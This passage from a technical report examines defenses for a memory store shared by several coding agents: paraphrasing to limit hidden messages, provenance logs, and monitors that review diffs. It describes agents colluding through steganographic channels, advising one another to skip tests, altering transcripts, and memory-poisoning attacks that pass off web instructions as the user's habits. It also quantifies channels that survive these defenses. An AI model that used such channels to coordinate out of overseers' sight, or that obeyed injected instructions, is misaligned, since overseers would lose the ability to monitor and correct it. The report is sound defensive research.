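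Before paraphrasing, some schemes carried several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. Afterward, almost all carried fewer than two bits, which gives the paper's figure of at most about 3 bits per kilobyte on average. At that rate, a megabyte of paraphrased notes could carry about 3,000 bits, or about 375 characters of plain text, which is enough for a short paragraph of instructions.

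The average conceals how unevenly the information may arrive. Roger and Greenblatt estimated capacity from f, the share of attempts in which the decoder recovered an entire n-bit message:

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

For long messages this is roughly f × n. If a 30-bit message arrives intact once in twenty attempts, the formula gives about 1.2 bits per answer, although the one successful attempt delivered all 30 bits. The formula also underestimates the true capacity because it counts partly correct messages as total losses.

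These results come from 2023 models and hiding schemes written by people. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledged that advanced models might find schemes that people would miss. They also expected problems if the best models became much more capable than the strongest model that operators could trust to paraphrase, because the weaker model might damage the text too much.

### Mild and aggressive paraphrasers

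Anwar and colleagues showed in 2026 that the effect of paraphrasing depends heavily on where the information is hidden. They studied paraphrasing as a test for hidden messages, but their experiment also shows how well it works as a defense. They trained a model to summarize loan applications and secretly indicate in each summary whether the applicant was English or Welsh. The model also learned to decide from a summary whether to accept the application. By design, nationality determined the correct decision, and the applicant's finances alone predicted it only about 70% of the time.

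The researchers tried six codes, and before the summaries were paraphrased, the model decided correctly every time with each code. The untrained version of the same model then paraphrased 1,000 summaries per code under each of two prompts. The mild prompt was an instruction to standardize the style and keep all details. The aggressive prompt was an instruction to disrupt every possible hidden channel, including formatting, word choice and sentence structure, while preserving the content.

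| What indicated nationality | Correct decisions after mild paraphrasing | Correct decisions after aggressive paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| The word "employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| A neutral summary or a skeptical one with invented risk categories | 100% | 95% |
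| A favorable or unfavorable view of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser completely disrupted only one code, the one based on the choice between active and passive sentences. It left the headings unchanged, so the code based on heading case survived, though a fixed rule that puts every heading in the same case would have removed it entirely. Canonicalization should therefore come first, leaving the paraphraser only the choices that no rule covers.

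The aggressive paraphraser disrupted all four codes based on formatting or wording, but had little effect on the two based on content. Some information may have remained despite the low scores, because the decoder had learned from the original summaries. A decoder trained on paraphrased summaries might have done better. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that agents can adapt to a paraphraser.

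The aggressive rewriting also damaged the summaries. A model compared the originals with the paraphrases and rated the content as preserved in 97% of cases for the mild version and 84% for the aggressive one. In one summary, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. In others, "12 years" became "a decade and a half", and "full-time" became "permanent". Some paraphrases added new claims.

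Such errors affected decisions even when the summaries contained no hidden code. Across 2,000 of these summaries, aggressive paraphrasing reduced correct rejections from 67% to 59% and raised correct acceptances from 71% to 74%. The vaguer wording removed warning signs such as high expenses, which made applicants look better than they were.

Anwar and colleagues planted these codes by training a model on clear examples. Codes that models develop on their own may be messier and easier to disrupt. Loan summaries also leave more room for interpretation than a log of test results would.

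In a separate experiment, researchers trained a small paraphraser to reveal hidden information instead of deleting it. A model had learned to track coin flips using code words, with "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The researchers rewarded the paraphraser for reducing the "steganographic gap", which is how much more the text helps a reader who knows the code than one who doesn't. They penalized it if the answer from the reader who knew the code changed. The paraphraser almost closed the gap by making the text more useful to the reader who didn't know the code, so an operator could see what the agents were saying. But this training required access to a reader who knew the code and a task on which knowing it made a difference.

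### Rewriting everything or only suspicious text

Paraphrasing every entry takes a lot of compute, so an operator may want to rewrite only what a detector flags. In *StegoGuard-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) compared the two approaches on 104 language model answers, each with a message hidden in its choice of synonyms. Rewriting every answer prevented a receiver from recovering the full message in 103 cases. When the same rewriter ran only on answers flagged by a detector set to limit false alarms, it prevented full recovery in one case.

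The rewriter worked equally well in both cases, but the detector missed nearly all the messages. A more sensitive setting protected more answers but also changed 35 of 104 clean ones. Dimgba and Williams used a separate clean-up for invisible characters, which ran whenever they appeared, regardless of the detector's result.

They also tested an attacker who could see whether the previous message had got through and switch to another hiding scheme. Switching recovered more bits, but the gains were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Varying the rewriter's output at random gave no lasting advantage. The experiment used two fairly small models and a fixed list of schemes. Its headline figures count only messages that arrived complete, so a message counted as stopped might still have delivered some useful bits.

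This favors rewriting every entry in a shared store. Rewriting does some damage to honest text, but the operator doesn't depend on a detector to recognize schemes it may never have encountered.

### Can enough rewriting prevent coordination?

It is tempting to conclude that an operator who rewrites thoroughly enough can stop unsanctioned coordination altogether. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

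1. Agents need to pass information to each other in order to coordinate.
2. Rewriting limits how much information can pass.
3. With enough rewriting, the limit falls below what the agents need.
4. Therefore, enough rewriting prevents coordination.

Agents can sometimes coordinate without exchanging information, by each picking the obvious option. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, report that GPT-4 could agree with a copy of itself on a random whole number about half the time. Rewriting a shared store does not prevent this. But agents still need a channel to share something that only one of them has found out, such as whether anyone is reviewing their changes this week.

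Suppose all six coding agents would skip a tedious check if they knew that nobody was reviewing their work. If one agent finds out, it needs only one bit, a "yes" or "no", to tell the others. At Roger and Greenblatt's rate, a megabyte of paraphrased notes has room for about 3,000 such answers.

In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) develops this objection. Lampson advised designers to reduce the capacity of channels they could not close, but Schroeder de Witt argues that limiting the number of leaked bits need not limit the harm. An ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging part of a record, whereas agents that reason about each other can use the few available bits for that part, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan. If the agents already have the same idea of which fact matters most, they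 don't need to use the channel to agree on it.

He says a conclusion about harm would be possible if the sender is not strategic, if the agents lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on the same harmful fact, or if the residual capacity is lower than that fact's entropy, the average number of bits needed to convey it. A yes-or-no fact has an entropy of at most one bit. If the answer is "yes" only 1% of the time, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, so an operator would have to remove almost all the capacity to meet the last condition.

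Schroeder de Witt accepts that limiting capacity still helps when the harm requires a lot of data. At 3 bits per kilobyte, agents would need about 85 kilobytes of paraphrased text to pass on a 256-bit encryption key, and about 27 megabytes for a 10-kilobyte source file. Paraphrasing therefore helps an operator worried about stolen code much more than one worried about a signal to start.

Schroeder de Witt's paper is a theoretical argument and doesn't measure how often agents share the necessary knowledge. In Motwani and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 agreed with a copy of itself on a simple encoding scheme about 56% of the time and on a complex one about 16%. They found that agreement rose with models' general ability, and today's models are far more capable than GPT-4.

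**Meaning survives a faithful paraphrase.** Even a perfect paraphraser has to keep what the writer said, and the writer may have had several reasonable things to say. Motwani and colleagues state the resulting limit in their Theorem 4: under ideal paraphrasing, the capacity of a hidden channel is at most the semantic entropy. This is the uncertainty about which meaning the agent will express in a given situation. If the possible meanings have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the limit is

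C ≤ −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For example, an agent might report which of eight bugs it will fix next. If it has no reason to prefer any of them and is equally likely to choose each, the limit is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A paraphraser can turn "I'll take bug 5 next" into "Bug 5 is the one I'm starting on", but it can't change the number without making the note false. The same limit applies to the 31 timeout settings in a structured file. In the loan experiment, the favorable and unfavorable views of the same facts survived because they were part of the summary's meaning.

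The theorem sets a maximum that agents might not reach in practice. But lowering it requires interfering with what agents decide, and Motwani and colleagues warn that changing the meaning of messages can harm the work. An overseer may also be unable to tell whether an agent had a good reason for ordering its tasks a certain way, because the agent may know things the overseer doesn't. The operator can sometimes avoid this problem with a rule such as "fix the oldest bug first", which permits only one choice and so lowers the maximum to zero bits. Such rules suit routine work better than decisions that need judgment.

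**Paraphrasing does not remove openly stated messages.** The experiments so far concern information that a reader would not notice. If an agent openly advises the others to skip a test, a faithful paraphraser repeats the advice in other words. Rewording also would not have removed the meaning of what OpenAI's agents posted on their message board.

Roger and Greenblatt also tried a paraphraser that saw the original question and kept only what was relevant to answering it. This could remove idle remarks from a notes file, but it might keep advice about a test, because that advice is relevant to the agents' task. Someone has to decide whether agents may give such advice, and a program that decides this is reviewing the text as well as rewording it.

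The argument therefore works only for hidden messages that need more bits than can survive the rewriting. An operator can rely on rewriting to make large secret transfers slow and difficult, as long as the agents can't put the information in the meaning of what they write.

### Costs and text that must stay exact

Fixed rules take almost no computation, while paraphrasing requires a model to read and rewrite every entry. In October 2023, Roger and Greenblatt estimated that using GPT-3.5 to paraphrase GPT-4 would increase the price by only 5% but the time to produce an answer by 50%. The prices are out of date, but the delay is still a problem in principle because other agents must wait for the paraphraser. An operator can reduce the waiting by paraphrasing long explanations in the background and sending urgent updates through a short form with fixed values.

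How much paraphrasing lowers quality depends on the kind of text. In the 2023 tests, it barely affected the judged quality of math explanations but lowered the scores on general instructions by 8%. It would do more harm to poetry and careful editing, where the exact wording matters.

Agents also revise notes repeatedly, so damage can build up if the store paraphrases the whole file each time. Suppose each pass independently spoiled 3% of the entries, as the mild paraphraser did with loan summaries. After ten passes, about 74% of the entries would be intact. At the aggressive paraphraser's rate of 16%, about 17% would be intact. Paraphrasing each new entry once and leaving older ones alone avoids most of this damage.

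Some text cannot be reworded. A program stops working if a paraphraser changes a function name in one file and not in the others. Error messages must stay exact to be useful for searching, and quotations, version numbers and measurements must also stay exact. Exempting these passages from paraphrase preserves them, but also lets through whatever the writer puts in them. An arbitrary eight-digit number can hold 26.6 bits, and a commit identifier of 40 hexadecimal digits can hold 160, far more than the paraphrased sentence around it.

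Checking exempt passages against the facts removes much of this capacity. If the store accepts only the identifiers of existing commits, and there are 1,024 of them, each identifier can carry at most ten bits instead of 160. A program can also insert measurements directly from the test log, so that agents never type them. Agents can still choose which commit or test to mention.

Code is the hardest content to paraphrase. Roger and Greenblatt note that a paraphraser may need to understand a program deeply to know whether it can safely swap two function calls. But they wanted the paraphraser to be weaker than the model that wrote the code, so it may suspect that the order of the calls carries a message but be unable to change it. It also can't easily replace a large prime number or an unusual example that might have been chosen to carry a message. They suggested penalizing agents for text that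 is hard to paraphrase and adopting coding standards that reduce optional choices, such as taking prime numbers only from a common cryptographic library.

For the six coding agents, a workable arrangement would be to run a formatter on the code, paraphrase the comments and notes, and use fixed forms for status reports. The agents could still choose names, algorithms and the order of many statements, so the code would be the largest channel left after rewriting.

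### When the store becomes training data

A paraphraser also adds something of its own to every entry it rewrites, which can matter if a developer later trains a model on the contents of the store. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal and asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model discarded paraphrases that didn't closely preserve the meaning, and a filter removed those containing words connected with the animal. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it about its favorite animal.

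The trained model named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a model trained on paraphrases from a version with no stated preference. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles, 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves, while the result for owls was not statistically significant. Even when a model that preferred dolphins faithfully paraphrased statements that dolphins were vicious or ugly, the model trained on those paraphrases named dolphins 18.1 points more often.

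A different model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had written the original sentences, so the preference came from the paraphraser. An operator who adds a paraphraser to clean up a store could therefore introduce a trait that none of the agents had. Inspecting the entries probably wouldn't reveal the trait, since Gisler and colleagues found no clear clues in the paraphrases' wording.

This is a risk of training, and the experiment gives no reason to think that an agent picks up such traits just by reading a paraphrased note. The experiment tested only copies of a single model and only preferences for animals. Evidence that traits pass between different models is mixed, so using a paraphraser from another model family might reduce the risk. Gisler and colleagues suggest that developers may still be able to protect themselves by tracking where their data came from and testing the model that generated it.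 In a paraphrased store, that means recording both the agent that first wrote each entry and the model that reworded it.

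## Recording who wrote what

The provenance of an entry (its author, time and inputs) is easy to confuse with authentication, integrity and trustworthiness.

Suppose the notes file contains the line "parser finished, all tests pass", and the provenance record gives agent 3 as its author. Authentication establishes that the program using agent 3's name was agent 3. Integrity means that nobody has changed the note or its record since. Trustworthiness depends on whether the tests pass. Agent 3 can misread the test results and write a false note, which would mislead every agent that relied on it even though the record was authentic and intact.

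### Entities, activities and agents

*PROV-DM* (2013), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides the standard vocabulary for provenance. It describes the history of data in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, so versions 12 and 13 of the notes file are separate entities. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, an organization or a running program. The operator is therefore also an agent in this sense, and the record can show that a coding agent acted on the operator's behalf.

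If agent 3 reads a test log and writes a note, its work session is an activity that used the log and generated the note. If agent 5 then uses the note, W3C calls the link between the two sessions a communication. The definition doesn't require either agent to intend to communicate, so it also covers agents that coordinate through the traces they leave.

Derivation is a stronger relation, because it requires that the first entity affected the second. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced a painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. The standard lets whoever keeps the record decide when one entity derives from another. That decision is difficult with language models, since an agent may read forty notes and act on only one.

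### Detecting changes to the record

A provenance record is stored data, so someone could alter it. A hash chain makes later alterations detectable. Let eᵢ be the i-th entry in the log and H a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. Each new fingerprint covers the latest entry and the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

As a toy example, let H(h, e) be the remainder when 31h + e is divided by 997, and start with h₀ = 0. Three agents record how many of their tests passed: 12, 40 and 25. Someone later changes the 40 to 50.

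| Entry | Original value | Original fingerprint | Altered value | Recomputed fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 40 | 412 | 50 | 422 |
| 3 | 25 | 833 | 25 | 146 |

The change affects the second fingerprint and therefore the third, so anyone who recomputes the chain gets 146 at the end instead of 833. A forger could easily defeat this toy function by also changing the third entry to 712, which brings the result back to 833. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a replacement entry for them.

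A forger who can rewrite the whole log can recompute every fingerprint. The only protection is to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint where the forger can't reach it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an agent authorization system that provides the latest fingerprint on request so that operators can store it elsewhere. The outside copy also exposes the removal of the last few entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. The system converts each record to a standard form before computing its fingerprint, because the same record written in two ways would otherwise produce different fingerprints.

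Large logs often repeatedly combine fingerprints in pairs until one remains. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, proving that an entry belongs to a log of a million takes only about 20 fingerprints (log₂ 1,000,000). *NovaFabric* (2026) notes that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses Merkle trees at the scale of the internet. The paper also traces linked hash chains to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

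### How summaries erase origin

When a model condenses several entries into one, the new entry has a single author and its sources can disappear. According to *Always-On Agents*, provenance is usually the first information lost when agents consolidate their memories.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent's memory can give an outsider's words the authority of the user. In the paper's example, a web page contains an instruction to resume workflow PM-A011 in future monitor setups. The agent's memory writer saves it as "user workflow memory: resume PM-A011 when handling monitor setup". In a later task, the instruction looks like one of the user's own habits.

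The researchers tested this on tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. When the small model Qwen2.5-3B wrote the summaries, 99% of the malicious cases entered memory disguised as user history or something similarly authoritative, but only 8.3% led to an unauthorized action in the next task. An operator who watched only for unauthorized actions would have missed most of the altered memories.

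Summaries can also make a claim sound more certain. Lin and colleagues describe tests in which an agent's stored notes sometimes expressed a user's claim more confidently than the user had. When researchers edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less. In a shared store, summaries can also make a claim look better supported. If agents 3 and 4 both repeat agent 2's guess in their summaries, agent 1 may count three agreeing sources when there is only one.

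### MemLineage

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records an author and an ancestry for every entry. Each writer signs its entries with a private key, and the store checks the signature and adds the entry to a Merkle log. The signature also covers a trust level, from 0 for trusted content to 3 for external content, and a list of parents, which are the entries that were in the model's context when it wrote the new one.

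Each parent p has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 that estimates how much it influenced the new entry c. The simplest version gives every retrieved parent a weight of 1, while another asks a second model to score them. The new entry takes the highest, and so least trusted, level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

Suppose an agent writes a summary from a trusted note and an outside web page, and the threshold is 0.3. If the web page has a weight of 0.5, the summary gets level 3. If the weight is 0.2, the summary counts as trusted. Before a sensitive action, such as making a payment or running code, a gate checks the memories the action is based on and blocks the action if they derive from untrusted content.

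Ouyang and Hou ran three scripted attacks against three configurations:

| Defense | Entry from an unregistered writer | Harmful entry under the agent's own name | Harmful summary that the agent wrote itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures and log | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

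Signatures failed in two of the three cases because the agent's signature was genuine. The attacker and the agent both followed a script, so the table shows how the mechanism works rather than how often attacks succeed in practice. In a test with a live model, GPT-5.3-codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials without a defense and in none with MemLineage. In another test, the researchers made the agent trust instructions in tool output, and attacks succeeded on all six banking tasks without MemLineage and on none with it. Refusing the payment let the agent complete only two of the six tasks, but replacing the attacker's payment details with those from a trusted bill raised this to four.

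The system took about 0.21 milliseconds to write an entry and 0.72 milliseconds to check eight entries. A model call typically takes hundreds of milliseconds, so the delay is negligible unless the operator uses a second model to score the parents.

The protection depends on a complete list of each entry's parents. When an agent wrote an entry without declaring its untrusted parent, the system treated the entry as trusted and the attack succeeded. Long chains of summaries can have the same effect. In one test, the weight started at 0.9 and fell by 30% at each step, so the fifth weight was 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22, which was below the threshold of 0.3, and the warning disappeared. Stricter settings closed these gaps, but one setting also blocked a legitimate request that had no recorded parent.

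### The Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall

In Xu and colleagues' Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, the platform labels each memory by how the content arrived, for example from a web page or from the user, and the model that writes summaries can't change the label. Each claim in a summary has no more authority than its least trusted source. The firewall compares that authority with the risk of the proposed action. An agent may use outside content to look something up, but it needs the user's recorded confirmation to send an email, buy something or change a password.

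In 30 attacks where a 14-billion-parameter model had summarized the memories, the firewall reduced the attacks' success rate from 93% to zero and allowed all 12 legitimate actions. The researchers also built a web sandbox in which an attack counted only if it changed something on a server. In the sandbox, a filter that looked for suspicious text let 30% of the attacks through and blocked every legitimate action. The firewall stopped all 20 attacks and allowed all five legitimate actions. In a test with a persistent memory store, it added an average delay of 0.147 milliseconds.

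These results depend on the platform's labels being correct. When the researchers removed 20% of the provenance labels, no attacks succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81%. Forging 10% of the confirmations allowed 8.8% of attacks to succeed.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) also argues that content's authority should be fixed by its origin when it is written. In Louck's tests on eight models, a defense modeled on MemLineage let through 47% of attacks that disguised where content came from. A stricter version stopped the attacks that relied on summaries but still let through 74% of those in which a trusted tool repeated an outsider's content, because the tool really was a trusted source. Louck's own design stopped them all. Louck also designed the benchmark and didn't run MemLineage itself, but Ouyang and Hou's test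 with the undeclared parent points to the same weakness.

### When every writer is authorized

Both systems are meant to ensure that content from an untrusted source doesn't gain authority as agents rewrite it. But every writer to the six coding agents' shared store may be authorized. MemLineage would then give all their entries level 0, so the maximum would also be 0 and the gate would let everything through, including a note in which agent 2 advises the others to skip a test. The operator could label the agents' entries as untrusted, but then the gate would block code from running whenever an agent relied on another's work.

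*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this situation. It describes a system that records which agent wrote and read each item in a shared memory. In tests on 2,700 synthetic tasks with four agents each, unsafe actions occurred in 1.5% of tasks when the system traced a memory's whole ancestry, and in 20.8% when it checked only the memory's own labels. But the labels marked content as private, poisoned, untrusted or revoked, and an ordinary note from an authorized agent would have none of these labels.

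For authorized agents, the main use of provenance is to reconstruct who influenced whom. Suppose that agent 1's new parser code fails test 14, and an investigator looks at the log at noon:

| Time | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Agent 2 | Writes a note: "Test 14 is too strict. Skip it." |
| 10:10 | Agent 5 | Reads agent 2's note |
| 10:25 | Agent 5 | Commits a settings change that turns off test 14 |
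| 10:30 | Agent 3 | Reads agent 2's note and nine others |
| 10:40 | Agent 3 | Writes a summary: "The team no longer runs test 14." |
| 11:05 | Agent 1 | Reads agent 3's summary |
| 11:20 | Agent 1 | Commits parser code that fails test 14 |
| 11:30 | Agent 4 | Reads agent 2's note for the first time |

The investigator starts with agent 1's commit and works backward. Agent 1 had read the summary, which agent 3 wrote after reading agent 2's note. Agent 1 never opened the note itself, so it saw agent 2's opinion only after agent 3 had restated it as a decision by the whole team. If the summary's record gave only its author, the investigator couldn't trace the opinion past agent 3.

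Working forward from the note also leads to agent 5's settings change. Agent 4 didn't read the note until 11:30, so the note can't have affected anything agent 4 did before then.

The log shows only that the summary could have influenced agent 1, which might have written faulty code anyway. To find out, the investigator could rerun agent 1's session several times with and without the line about test 14. If the code failed test 14 in 18 of 20 runs with the line and 2 of 20 without it, the line very likely mattered. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, cites systems that use counterfactual comparisons, among other methods, to identify which agent and step caused a failure. It also describes provenance for agents' memory as underdeveloped and calls for records of which agent introduced a claim and which agents checked or reused it.

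The same search helps the operator decide what to undo. Lin and colleagues cite a study of an agent that learned new skills from its earlier work. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance, and also removing everything that descended from them recovered more, though not all of it. In the example, deleting only agent 2's note would leave the summary, the settings change and the parser code in place.

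### What the record misses

Git records commits but not who read them. If agent 3's read at 10:30 were missing from the log, the log would no longer show the path from agent 2 to agent 1. Good results don't show that reads were authorized. When Wang and colleagues removed their permission filter, every unauthorized read they observed succeeded, yet task success rose slightly, from 95.0% to 96.0%.

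A hash chain doesn't help with events that never reach the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another logging design, promises to preserve the events that reach the recorder, but explicitly not that all events will reach it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends comparing an agent's log with a record that the agent doesn't write and that every relevant action has to reach. In an invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The mail system recorded one delivery for which the authorization server has no approval. If the server's log is complete, that email disproves the claim. To support the claim, the firm would need evidence that its records captured every email.

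If a shared store's log includes a read of agent 3's summary by agent 1, that disproves the claim that agent 1 never saw it. The absence of such a read supports the claim only if all access to the store goes through the service that keeps the log.

If agents 2 and 5 use the same credential, as agents did at OpenAI, then when agent 5 reads agent 2's note, the log looks as if one agent had reread its own note. Signing the notes doesn't solve this if the agents share a signing key.

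**Traces outside the logged fields.** Zhao notes that a draft internet standard for authorizing agents requires logs to include the action an agent requested but doesn't require details such as an email's recipient. A build-cache log with only the required fields would show that an agent requested an entry but not which one, so it would miss a message encoded in the choice of name. Failed requests belong in the log too. Even a log with every name may not record times precisely enough to show a message encoded in the timing of requests.

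Agents shouldn't keep their own records, as the altered transcripts at OpenAI show. The service that runs the store should write the log instead. A hash chain doesn't make an agent's own log trustworthy, because the agent can enter a false event at the outset and the chain will preserve it.

Agents shouldn't be able to read the full log either, because it would become another piece of shared state. If agent 5 could see which notes agent 2 had read, agent 2 could signal to it by reading them in a particular order, much as Lampson's service could by opening and closing a file. The operator can keep the record of reads private and still show agents the author and time of each note, which help them judge it.

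### Costs of keeping and using the record

The record can quickly outgrow the work it describes. Wang and colleagues' graph averaged about 40 items and 247 links for one short task with four agents. A reduced version kept about 25 items and 71 links, and task success fell only from 95.0% to 94.3%.

Saving full copies of everything agents read takes far more space than saving a fingerprint of each entry. If six agents each read 500 entries an hour, and the entries average 20 kilobytes, full copies take up 60 megabytes an hour, while 32-byte fingerprints take up 96 kilobytes. Fingerprints are enough if the store also keeps old versions of its entries, so that an investigator can find the matching text.

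Keeping old versions creates a privacy problem, because personal data in a log nobody can alter is hard to delete on request. *Always-On Agents* regards this conflict as unresolved. The system in *aiAuthZ* partly solves it by encrypting sensitive content and later erasing it, while keeping the record that an event took place. The chain remains valid because its fingerprints don't depend on the encrypted text. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes a design that encrypts content by default and can reveal one event at a time to an auditor. Even without the content, the record may still show who worked on what and when.

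The largest burden may be the time investigators spend. If an agent reads 40 entries before each one it writes, tracing an entry back three steps can involve 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 paths, although many will pass through the same entries. A program can list the paths, but someone still has to judge which ones mattered.

A log also prevents nothing unless someone or something acts on it. Louck tested this by removing the hash-chained log from an otherwise complete defense. The rates of successful attacks and completed tasks stayed the same, because the gate blocked attacks and the log only recorded the gate's decisions. In the six-agent example, agent 5 read agent 2's note eight minutes after it appeared. A monitor that judged the note in that time could have stopped the advice from spreading, but by noon the investigator could only find out how far it had spread.

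## Having monitors review changes

Monitors usually read only the diff of each change, so they can judge a two-line edit without rereading a 2,000-line file. The diff also shows deletions, which a monitor would miss by reading only the new version.

Reviewing a change before it takes effect keeps other agents from reading a bad entry, but the agent's work can't be used until the verdict arrives. Reviewing it afterward avoids this delay, but other agents may act on a bad entry before the verdict, and the operator then has to undo the consequences as well as the change. An operator can also run monitors over old records, as OpenAI did in retrospective tests after its 2026 incidents.

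A monitor can read every change or only a sample. Suppose agents make 10,000 writes a day and 10 of them are part of unsanctioned coordination. A monitor that reads a random 5% of writes, and recognizes 90% of the bad ones it reads, has about a 37% chance of catching at least one of the 10 that day. Sampling is therefore better for estimating how common a problem is than for stopping it.

The reviewer can be a person or a model, and can look at each change alone or together with earlier ones. If agents make 10,000 writes, a model can read them all. A person can read only a few, but may know what the operator wants even where nobody wrote it down. Many operators would have a model read everything and a person read what the model flags.

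### One edit from proposal to verdict

In a store with review before saving, agent 2 submits its note about test 14 to a queue. The service that runs the store then computes the diff itself, so it doesn't depend on agent 2's description of the change:

```
  Test 13: passes.
- Test 14: fails on empty input. Nobody assigned.
+ Test 14 is too strict. Skip it.
```

The minus sign marks a line the edit deletes, and the plus sign marks a line it adds. This diff shows that agent 2 also removed a bug report, which the new line alone would not show.

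Fixed rules run first, since a program can reject invisible characters or an overlong entry without calling a model. The monitor then receives the diff, its provenance and the operator's policy. In this example, the policy allows agents to report test results but forbids them from telling one another to skip tests.

If the monitor approves the edit, the service checks that nobody has changed the file in the meantime, because the verdict covers only the diff the monitor saw. It then saves the new version. If the monitor rejects the edit, the file stays as it was and agent 2 learns that it has to try something else. If the monitor escalates, the service holds the edit for a person to review.

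Agent 2's instruction breaks the policy, but its claim about test 14 might be right, and the diff doesn't contain enough information to tell. The monitor therefore escalates to a person, who runs the test, finds that it wrongly fails some correct code, and writes a new line: "Test 14 is under repair. Keep running it."

The other agents must not be able to see the queue, or they could read a pending edit as easily as a saved one. The monitor also has to treat the diff as untrusted text, since an edit could include a false claim that another reviewer has approved it. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for misuse of AI services and had six people attack it for two months. The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which they tried to mislead it with fake approvals and similar text.

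### What reviewers catch

Code review is the nearest everyday equivalent. A programmer or agent submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a repository, and reviewers comment on it before someone merges it into the main version.

In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) tested eight leading models on 350 pull requests from open-source projects. The models received the diff with a short summary, and another model judged whether their comments matched the problems that human reviewers had raised. The eight models found between 15% and 31% of those problems.

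All eight models performed worse when the prompt described the surrounding code and tests in addition to the diff and summary, which lengthened it from about 2,000 tokens to about 2,500. Kumar attributes this to attention spread too thinly over the input. But 500 extra tokens is very little for a modern model, so the arrangement of the material may have mattered more than its length.

*OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares a review system of that name with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and also counts how many of the comments were correct:

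| Reviewer | Share of known problems found | Share of comments that matched a known problem |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview, with various models | 12–20% | 25–38% |
| Claude Code with Claude 4.6 Opus or Qwen3.7-Max | 23–29% | 7–8% |
| Claude Code with Claude 4.8 Opus | 13% | 16% |

OpenCodeReview makes fewer mistaken comments partly because a second pass deletes any that the diff directly contradicts. But no setup found even a third of the known problems.

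These figures probably understate how well a monitor would catch open messages. A sentence telling everyone to skip a test is much easier to notice than a subtle bug, and newer models should do better than those Kumar tested in March. The figures may overstate how well a monitor would catch hidden messages, which needn't introduce any bug.

Kumar's benchmark can't provide a detection rate for people, because it treats the problems human reviewers raised as the complete list. Other studies measure whether and how soon people look at agents' changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that agents submitted to popular repositories. About 13,000 had a recorded review. Agents alone reviewed 7,625 of these, people alone reviewed 1,316, and both reviewed 4,034. Maintainers may have read some of the pull requests that had no recorded review without leaving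 a comment.

Human reviewers are also slow to start. Of the five coding agents in *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), Claude Code had the longest median wait for a first human review, at 12.6 hours. At that pace, if an operator required human approval for every line in the notes file, the agents would be working from notes that were often half a day out of date.

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), maintainers merged 68.4% of the pull requests that only people had reviewed and 45.2% of those that only review agents had commented on. The paper links the difference to low-value comments from review agents. Maintainers may also have chosen to review the changes they already wanted, so the difference is weak evidence about the accuracy of the reviews.

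### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when bad writes are rare. Take a monitor far better than any of those code reviewers, which catches 90% of bad writes and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones. Of the 10,000 daily writes, 10 are bad and 9,990 are harmless:

- True alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- Share of alarms that are real: 9 ÷ 109 ≈ 8%

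If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking the 109 alarms each day takes about nine hours. Eleven out of twelve are false, and a tired reviewer may start dismissing alarms without reading them.

Catching more bad writes would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. Even if the monitor caught all ten, that share would be only 9%. Reducing false alarms would raise it much more. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless writes, there would be about ten false alarms a day, and nearly half of all alarms would be real. A narrow policy can help, because "don't tell other agents to skip tests" gives the monitor fewer reasons to flag harmless writes than "report anything unusual".

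### Adding a second reviewer

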